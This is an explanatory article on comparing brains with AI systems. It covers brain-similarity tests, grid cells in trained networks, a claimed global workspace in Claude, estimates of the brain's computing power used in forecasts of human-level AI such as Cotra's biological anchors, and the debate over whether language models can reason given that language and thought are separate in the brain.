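Newer tests, such as the one in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), are stricter. Each visual area in a person's brain has a characteristic pattern of similarity to the other areas, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. The test checks whether a model of an area reproduces that area's pattern, and even highly ranked models often failed. Models that did equally well on the ordinary score differed sharply on this test.

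*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) argues from an experiment that resemblance to the brain is necessary for strong performance. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and the models became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. Changing a model on purpose gives much better evidence than a correlation, but the conclusion goes too far. Brain activity during reading reflects word meanings and grammar, so removing whatever predicts it is likely to remove information that any system would need for those tasks. The experiment suggests that brains and good language models share useful information, though they could still process it in different ways.

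### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Researchers can also compare a network with a brain by looking for a distinctive type of cell. Grid cells, in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of many points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor of a room. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. For example, someone who takes three steps east and four steps north can work out, without seeing the starting point, that it is five steps away.

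Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, trained networks to do path integration and found grid-like units, although the grids were often square. In a more famous Nature paper the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on simulated rat movements, and about a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. A program that used this network learned to navigate virtual mazes and took shortcuts when they opened. Silencing its most grid-like units reduced its performance more than silencing other units did.

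This was weaker evidence for a shared solution than it first seemed. The researchers hadn't trained the network to form grids, but they had trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire in one part of a room, rather than to report its position as a pair of coordinates. They had also decided what that activity looked like.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how much such choices matter in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures and settings. Nearly 90% learned path integration, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like units, even though one such unit was enough for a network to count. Grids did not appear when the networks had to output coordinates, or when each simulated place cell had a simple bump of activity around its preferred location. Grids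 did appear when the researchers surrounded the bump with a dip, and the width of the bump set the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and his co-authors concluded that the earlier results came largely from choices researchers made knowing what they wanted to find.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli, Yamins and others replied in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Not in Trained Path Integrators*. They had already published a mathematical theory of which settings should produce triangular grids, and they argued that the 11,000 networks behaved as it predicted. On this view, the low success rate shows only that Schaeffer mostly tried settings where the theory predicts no grids.

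Both sides can be right about the simulations. A theory of when grids appear is a real achievement, and it explains the result better than a lucky choice of settings would. But it also implies that learning to navigate is not enough to produce grids, contrary to the most exciting interpretation of Banino's result. The 10% figure also depends on which settings Schaeffer tried, so it doesn't measure how likely grids are in general.

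*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of this work, reports concerns that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, which can form evenly spaced blobs by chance. The review is more positive about later models, finding that grids emerge in networks that have to represent position efficiently and update it as they move, though some of these models had parts of the brain's organisation built in. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) also found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. This fits the idea that grids are a useful code, but makes them weaker evidence that a network navigates as a rat does.

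In the large experiment, thousands of networks learned path integration without grid-like units, so a machine doesn't need them for this task. Grid cells might still help a brain resist noise or save energy.

### A "global workspace" in a language model

Global workspace theory holds that most brain processing is automatic and unconscious, and that a small amount of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for speech, reasoning and control of behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue that Claude has something that works similarly.

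The Jacobian lens measures how much a language model's later output would change if its internal activity changed slightly. A table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Deric Bownds' MindBlog, 2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. For example, if a small increase in one pattern of activity makes the word "spider" more likely by 2, 4 and 6 units in three different texts, the average effect is 4. The lens would then link that pattern to spiders even when the model was writing about something else.

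Anthropic's researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. They say the model can report, control and reason with its contents, much as people can with conscious thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as lying within a band of the model's middle layers.

The model's ability to report these patterns is weak evidence for the analogy, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's words. Evidence that the model also reasons with them is more informative, because selecting patterns this way doesn't guarantee that it does. The measurements concern what the patterns do inside Claude. They don't show that its circuits resemble the brain's, and they are not a brain score.

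The theory on the other side of the comparison is also disputed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium tested 256 people and confirmed only some of the predictions it had agreed on in advance with the theory's supporters.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, so they are well qualified to judge the comparison between language models and brains. They are not entirely independent, because Anthropic invited their comments for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the researchers revised the work partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example of the method on an open model, which anyone can examine. *J-Space* concludes that Anthropic's work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The work also doesn't show how capable Claude is.

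## Dating human-level AI from the brain's computing power

Comparing brains and machines only by how much computation each does is an older method than the brain score. If someone knew how many operations a brain performs per second, they could use the falling price of computers to estimate when machines would match it. This method has produced some of the most influential forecasts of human-level AI.

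The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual unit of speed is FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The estimates differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up the question in the early 1970s because his computer was far too slow for robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second for the brain, a million times more than AI researchers' computers could perform.

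In the mid-1980s he made a more careful estimate from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood the retina unusually well, and engineers had written vision programs that did some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the arithmetic:

- The retina sends signals along about a million fibres, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image.
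- It processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions a second.

Moravec then scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. In the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

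The figure for the retina is reasonable, although it depends on how efficiently programmers wrote the vision software. Scaling that figure up to the whole brain is much less well supported, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation as the retina, either per neuron or per cubic centimetre. No experiment has shown that either is true.

People still disagree about what date Moravec drew from this. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec forecasts human-level AI for about 2010. That was when Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted a supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec's defenders reply that the relevant section is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Moravec himself writes that he expected a $10,000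 computer to reach 10¹³ by about 2020 or 2030, and that his earlier dates had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. His later writing also gives dates after 2010. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) puts the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, and his *Rise of the Robots* predicts that machines will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

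The evidence favours the later dates. Moravec wrote his account 16 years after the book, but the heading comes from the book. He seems to have meant 2010 as the date for one very expensive machine, and he thought AI progress depended on the computers that ordinary researchers could use.

His hardware forecast was good. By 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times his original target. But nobody had a program that would make such a chip as capable as a person, so reaching the brain's estimated speed was not enough for human-level AI.

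### Four ways to estimate a brain's speed

The most thorough investigation of the brain's computing power is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating that power. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

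The mechanistic method asks how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. In its simplest form, it multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per signal

Carlsmith finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible for the brain. The low end comes from 10¹⁴ synapses, an average of one spike every ten seconds and one FLOP for each signal that crosses a synapse (10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³). The high end comes from 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike a second and 100 FLOP per signal (10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷).

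The three inputs aren't equally well supported. Researchers have counted synapses in small samples of tissue and scaled up. They have measured firing rates, but only in a tiny share of neurons, and electrodes more easily pick up the active ones. The FLOP per signal is an assumption, and it accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in the range. About one operation is enough if a synapse only multiplies its input by a weight, as in an artificial network. If the chemistry of the synapse and the shape of the dendrites also matter to the computation, the number should be higher.

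Carlsmith's functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales up the machine's computing power to estimate the whole brain's, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because researchers don't know exactly what the visual cortex computes, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the equivalent of one FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computing power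 than this.

The communication method starts from how fast signals move around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* makes a similar estimate. It compares the rate at which brains and supercomputers pass messages along connections, then assumes that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as the supercomputers. This gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether brains have this ratio.

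Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates. He adds that his methods are not direct guides to the minimum computation needed, since a better design might need far less than a brain does.

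Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts, partly because researchers were estimating different things. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain and got 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵, depending on how much biological detail the emulation includes. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar narrow tasks, and concluded that the whole brain's basic capacity is below 10¹⁵. Someone forecasting when machines will be able to do what people do has no obvious reason to use the emulation figures.

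### Cotra's model

The brain's speed is used to estimate how much computation it takes to run a human-level system, but developers also have to train the system, which takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact, so it isn't quite the same as human-level AI. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

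Nobody knows how much computation such a model would need, so Cotra estimated it using several comparisons with biology, known as biological anchors. The table gives the central estimate for each anchor and the weight she gave it, as summarised by Epoch AI. All the estimates assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What training would require | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
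| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
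| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight, and they use only one fact about brains, the estimate of FLOP/s. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of the brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. The calculation is roughly:

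training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of trials

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For example, suppose a model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, the horizon is 30 seconds, and training takes 3 × 10¹⁴ trials. The total is about 10³² FLOP, the same as the short-horizon anchor. Cotra took the number of trials from research on how networks improve with size and data, but she had no way to measure the right horizon and called it the largest source of uncertainty.

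Karnofsky explains why the horizon is hard to settle. Writing an essay takes hours, but a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by repeating that short task. If scientific research also breaks down into short steps, training might take thousands of times less computing power than if the model has to learn from whole projects.

The evolution anchor relies on rough biological assumptions. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with the nervous system of a nematode worm on average. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over about a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds) works out to a few thousand FLOP/s per animal. Evolution also searched blindly, so a developer using backpropagation would probably need much less computation.

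The other half of the model projects when a developer could pay for all this. Cotra assumed that:

- the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, up to a limit that depended on the anchor
- the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million
- spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy

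Combining the two halves gave an 8% chance that training would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Testing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does this much computation in 32 years, which is about 10⁹ seconds:

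10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Google's PaLM language model had used 2.5 times the lifetime figure by 2022. GPT-4, released in 2023, is estimated to have used about 20 to 30 times the figure. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over 100 times the figure. None of these models had an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

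Cotra expected the simple figure to be too low. Engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and the figure implied a good chance that a system like AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, would be transformative. She therefore set her central estimate at 10²⁸, about 10,000 times the simple figure, and still gave the anchor only 5% of the weight.

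Developers may have passed the adjusted figure too. The anchor assumes 2020 algorithms, and later ones need fewer FLOP for the same result. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Epoch AI recently estimated, the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok-3 was equivalent to more than 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is good evidence against the lifetime anchor as a forecast, but it doesn't show that people learn more efficiently in every respect. Grok-3 learned mostly from text, and a child learns from much less text.

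### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the whole method is a mistake. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast people's understanding of AI grows, and how much computing power a given level of understanding requires. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know very little about the second and almost nothing about the third. Moravec couldn't date human-level AI from his graph of computer speeds, even though the graph was accurate.

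Yudkowsky also argues that a machine could match a person with less computation than a brain uses. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to compensate by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast computer can imitate many slow processors by doing each one's work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need the result of one step before starting the next. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation.

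The point about speed is sound in principle, though it gives no estimate of how much computation a fast machine would save. The point about energy is weaker, because a brain could waste energy on every operation and still need few operations. Carlsmith's estimates are compatible with both points, since he asked how much computation would be enough.

The objection to Cotra's model is that her numbers describe one way of building AI, and the first human-level system might work differently. It might not even have the properties she estimated, such as a parameter count. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He also cited "Platt's law", the half-joking observation that people always forecast human-level AI for 30 years in the future, as Cotra did when her 2020 report gave a date of 2050.

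Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) that the model is better understood as a soft upper bound. By the time developers can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, but still treated her median as a central estimate because she thought other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data, might cause delays.

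Karnofsky responded to Platt's law by saying that people who use the model don't have to arrive at 30 years. His own median estimate was 40 years away, and several people who had used the same report expected transformative AI within 15 years. He also thought Moravec's forecast, which he read as 2010 to 2020, was impressive for 1988, when most people would have dismissed the idea entirely.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the upper-bound argument. He wrote that it works only if the brute-force method can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thought it probably couldn't. This is their main disagreement, and because it is about machines, knowing the brain's FLOP/s more exactly would not help to settle it.

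Developments since 2021 have mostly supported Karnofsky's view. Language models became far more capable than GPT-3 as developers used more computation, and the leading systems are still based on neural networks. But developers also added new kinds of training, such as rewarding models for correct answers to long problems, so nobody has cleanly tested what the 2020 method could have done on its own.

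Reading the forecast as an upper bound also makes it less useful, because an upper bound of 2050 gives no reason to doubt a forecast of 2030. Karnofsky accepted this, saying the model provides no positive argument for changing the mind of someone who expects AI sooner for other reasons.

### What Cotra got wrong

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come largely from computation and would be fairly smooth, and that her estimates of spending and prices were close. In his view, her median date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or a tripling.

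Cotra took her figure mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test like AlexNet's but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten reports later research that found the opposite pattern, with efficiency improving faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains.

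Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had identified it as a weak point, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had correctly guessed that progress would be faster. Hobbhahn also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for such growth rates, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

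Alexander takes his growth figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on the model that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. His review uses 3.6x for two different yearly growth rates. The first is the growth in physical computation that Epoch AI measured. Multiplying it by the threefold gain from algorithms gives 10.7x a year in "effective" computation. The second is the total growth, including algorithms, that Cotra and Davidson expected.

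The report card has different numbers for both. It puts growth in physical computation at four to five times a year and total growth at about 12x, compared with about 2.5x in Davidson's original model. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5x a year:

- price halving every 2.5 years: 1.32x
- spending doubling every 2 years: 1.41x
- algorithms halving the requirement every 2 to 3 years: 1.26x to 1.41x
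- total: 2.3x to 2.6x

Cotra's model assumed faster growth before 2025, so 3.6x might be a fair average for some period, but it is too high for most of the forecast. Correcting the figure would strengthen Alexander's conclusion that she underestimated growth.

His explanation of the revised date is less accurate. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's growth figures. In the report card, those figures alone move the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the required computation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moves the date to 2032. Together the two changes give late 2028, and the average over a range of scenarios is about 2030.

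Crox based the lower requirement on a rough estimate that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on an assumption about how much more computation would get them to 100%. The calculation is shaky, but it starts from what machines can do instead of how fast a brain is. At least in Davidson's model, the lower requirement changed the date more than the new growth figures did.

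### How much the brain estimate matters

Alexander puts a typical anchor about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at a constant rate of growth, and how far an error of four orders of magnitude, the width of Carlsmith's range for the brain, shifts the date.

| Growth in effective computation | Time to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | Shift from 4 orders of magnitude |
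|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 30 years | 10 years |
| 3.6x a year | 22 years | 7 years |
| 10.7x a year | 12 years | 4 years |

Each figure is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth rate. At 10.7x a year, for example, computation grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes 12 / 1.03, or about 11.7 years. Counting from 2020, the three rates give dates of about 2050, 2042 and 2032. The first is close to Cotra's median, even though this calculation leaves out her limits on growth.

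A forecaster who was wrong about the brain by a factor of 10,000 could therefore do better than one who knew the brain's speed exactly but underestimated growth. However, the table understates the effect of the brain estimate if training data grows in proportion to network size, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised. A network 10,000 times larger would then take 100 million times as much computation to train, which would shift the date by about 14 or 8 years at the two faster rates.

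The choice of horizon matters about as much. The short and long anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, which is about nine years of growth at 3.6x a year or five at 10.7x. Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs to learn from, which can be much shorter than the tasks it can do afterwards. Models that learned largely by predicting the next token can now do work that takes people hours, which makes short horizons look more plausible. Astral Codex Ten argues instead that progress has ruled out the short anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours without being transformative. That argument treats the horizon as the length of the tasks a model can do.

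### Current forecasts

Nobody has found a reliable way to date human-level AI. Alexander's impression, which doesn't come from a survey, is that current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that the later ones come mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median estimate from 2050 to 2040.

Crox's report card shows how much the date can vary within a single model. AI becomes able to automate the whole economy in 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario, in 2035 or 2036 in his conservative one, and by the end of 2026 in his aggressive one. By October 2026, nothing close to the aggressive scenario had happened.

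All these dates depend on how long the recent growth lasts. OpenAI's total computing power grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that the company's plans imply growth of about 2.5x a year up to 2027. These figures include the computing used to serve customers, so they don't directly measure the largest training run. The report card estimates that training computation can keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. If physical computation grew 2.5x a year and algorithms still tripled in efficiency each year, growth of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 14 years. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, as Cotra assumed, it would take about 23 years.

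The forecasts also refer to different events. A system could match people at most office work without being able to run a factory, and a company could have such a system for years before the system changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two forecasters who give dates ten years apart may therefore agree about how fast the technology is improving.

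## The argument that language is separate from thought

Large language models learn mainly from text, and in the human brain the areas that process language are separate from the areas used for reasoning. Some people have concluded that a language model can't reason, however large it becomes. This argument is about what kind of machine a language model is, whereas arguments from the brain's computing power are about how big a machine has to be. The neuroscience is strong, so most of the doubt is about the bridge premise that connects brains to machines.

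### What the language areas respond to

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that people use language mostly to share thoughts that they form by other means. In the paper, "language" means knowledge of words and grammar, which people use to turn thoughts into sentences and sentences back into thoughts. "Thought" means knowledge of the world and reasoning with it.

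To find the language areas, researchers scan people with fMRI while they read sentences and lists of invented words such as "blunker". The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it. Its exact position varies, so researchers locate it in each person separately, then measure how strongly it responds while the same person does another task.

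In 2020, Anna Ivanova and colleagues tested whether the brain's language network responds to computer code. They scanned 24 people reading programs in Python and 19 reading programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. They also gave both groups the same problems written as English sentences. The language network responded strongly to the sentences, but weakly or not at all to the code. This is surprising for Python, which is made largely of English words and has its own grammar.

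The evidence on reasoning about other people's minds was harder to interpret. Cory Shain and colleagues measured the language network in 151 people and found that it responded more to stories about false beliefs than to comparison stories. But differences in wording between the two sets of stories explained most of this effect, and the effect disappeared in a task without words.

Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians as they judged whether spoken statements were true. Activity in the language areas varied with the statements' grammar but not their mathematical content. Mathematics, logic and code mostly engage the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task. Thinking about other people's beliefs engages the theory of mind network.

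Fedorenko and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the language network "largely silent" during every form of thought tested so far. One of the studies they cite found that the network responds when people judge whether a pictured event makes sense, although less than it does to a sentence about the same event. A scan can't show whether the judgement requires the network or whether the network is merely active at the time, perhaps because people silently describe the picture to themselves. To find out, researchers have to test people whose language network is badly damaged.

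### People who reason without language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. In the study of pictured events, two people with very severe aphasia did badly at matching sentences to pictures but did nearly as well as other people at judging whether the pictures made sense. Their language network was therefore not necessary for judging the pictures.

Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with large lesions on the left side of the brain and severe problems with grammar. Someone with this kind of damage may be unable to tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion", which differ only in word order. The men could still subtract, even though order matters there too (12 − 5 and 5 − 12 have different answers). They could also solve problems with brackets, which have a nested structure much like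 that of a complex sentence.

Other patients with severe aphasia have done algebra, worked out what causes what, and understood that another person holds a false belief. Most of these studies cover only one person or a few, but a few cases are enough to refute the claim that a particular kind of thinking requires language, as long as the patients have really lost language. The researchers carefully checked that the patients had trouble with words and grammar themselves, not just with hearing or speaking.

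Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) studied a larger group of 80 people with brain lesions. Damage to the multiple demand network predicted lower scores on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, while damage to the language network did not. This result agrees with the scans and is stronger evidence than either the scans or the single cases alone.

Language can also remain intact when reasoning is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome, whose grasp of words and grammar can be close to typical despite an intellectual disability. Some people with brain damage also speak fluently but struggle to solve problems. Fluent language is therefore poor evidence of good reasoning, even in people.

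### Researchers who give language a larger role

Almost all the patients with aphasia had used language for decades before they lost it. Perhaps they needed it to learn to reason, but not afterwards. Dedre Gentner and others have found that children do better on some problems about how objects relate to each other after learning a word such as "same", or after hearing a large object called "daddy" and a small one "baby". Practice with certain kinds of sentence may also help children understand that people can hold false beliefs.

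Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can help people reason, but doubt that reasoning depends on them, even in childhood. Their best evidence comes from deaf children whose parents didn't know sign language and who spent years with little language of any kind. The lack of language seriously harmed these children, and some of their reasoning developed late, but they could still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relationships. Babies and many animals also solve problems without language. Language may still play a large practical role in reasoning, and the evidence about development is less settled than the evidence about adults.

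Another proposal is that language joins up kinds of knowledge that the brain otherwise keeps apart, such as the shape of a room and the colour of its walls. Fedorenko and colleagues reject this because people with severe aphasia can still find their way around.

Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, makes a more fundamental objection. He draws on Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar and the philosophy of art to argue that language isn't "for" communication, or for anything else. In his view, it creates thoughts, which people use mainly to communicate with themselves. He argues from theory and offers no new evidence from patients or scans, so it is hard to see how his view explains three men who could calculate with so little grammar.

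Some neuroscientists also dispute how sharply the brain separates language from everything else. Fedorenko and colleagues have responded to one such challenge, a paper called *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*. Much of the scanning work comes from Fedorenko's laboratory, although several other groups have found similar results for logic, mathematics and code. On balance, the evidence very strongly supports the claim that adults can reason without using language, but not that language contributes little to thought, a claim Fedorenko and colleagues don't make.

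### Riley's argument

Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture called Cognitive Resonance, turned this research into an argument about AI in November 2025, in The Verge's *Large language mistake*. He was responding to the heads of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, who had each said that superhuman AI was close. One can set out his argument like this:

1. Large language models are models of language. They find correlations between tokens and predict what comes next.
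2. In people, thinking is largely independent of language.
3. A machine can't learn from text what the brain does outside its language network.
4. So language models imitate how people communicate but not how they think, and more text and more computing power won't give them general intelligence.

Riley argues for the first two premises but never states the third, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

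In a shorter version of the argument, he writes that people who lose language can still think, but if you take language away from a language model, "you are left with literally nothing at all." The comparison is misleading because a stroke destroys part of a brain that has already learned, while taking away a model's language removes everything it learned from. A brain that had never received any signals from the world couldn't do much either.

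Riley expects the objection that a machine might reach human-level intelligence by another route, as chess programs beat people without playing the way people do. In The Verge, he answers "Maybe!", then says there is no obvious reason to think training on text will lead to general intelligence. That is a much weaker claim than the headline of Futurism's report on the essay, Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, which rules out the possibility.

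The essay was popular. According to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a critical reply on Substack, Riley was pleased by praise from Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who had just left Meta, and from Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn. LeCun wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works, and he has long said that language models will not reach general intelligence.

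A US federal court cited the essay within days. In *Jarrus v. Governor of Michigan*, decided on 2 December 2025, a man and his mother who were representing themselves had filed a document written with ChatGPT that cited real cases but misdescribed the rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) reproduces the passage in which Judge F. Kay Behm quotes Riley's sentence that language models "emulate the communicative function of language". The legal commentary Evans Legal's *Problems with “Chatbots”* includes the court's citation, which names Riley and his essay.

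But The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* (2025) overstates the essay's role in saying that the judge used it to justify the sanctions. A magistrate judge had already warned the plaintiffs that each AI citation might cost them $200. They submitted three false ones, so Behm fined them a total of $600. They would have owed the money whether or not language models can reason, because they were responsible for checking what they filed.

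In the *Consolidated Opinion and Order Imposing Sanctions for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued before Riley's essay appeared, Behm had also punished lawyers over their use of AI. Mealey's *Chatbots Are ‘Word Guessers,’ Judge Says In Sanctioning Attorneys $1,485* (2025) reported that a Michigan judge compared chatbots to "word guessers", apparently in the same order. The court heard no evidence about neuroscience that would make its citation of Riley's essay a reason to believe it.

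### Can a machine learn to reason from text?

The missing premise is that a machine can't learn from text what the brain does outside its language network. Brain scans can't establish this, because they show where an adult's brain reasons, not what a different kind of learner would need to acquire the same ability. Brains also process sights and sounds in separate areas, yet engineers have trained the same kind of network, the transformer, on both.

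The premise also equates text with language. Developers train language models on computer programs, mathematical proofs and worked calculations, which the brain's language network responds to weakly or not at all. When a model has to predict what follows "347 + 589 =", being able to add would improve its predictions, because there are far too many possible sums to memorise. The model would then be learning arithmetic from text, although arithmetic isn't a language task for the brain.

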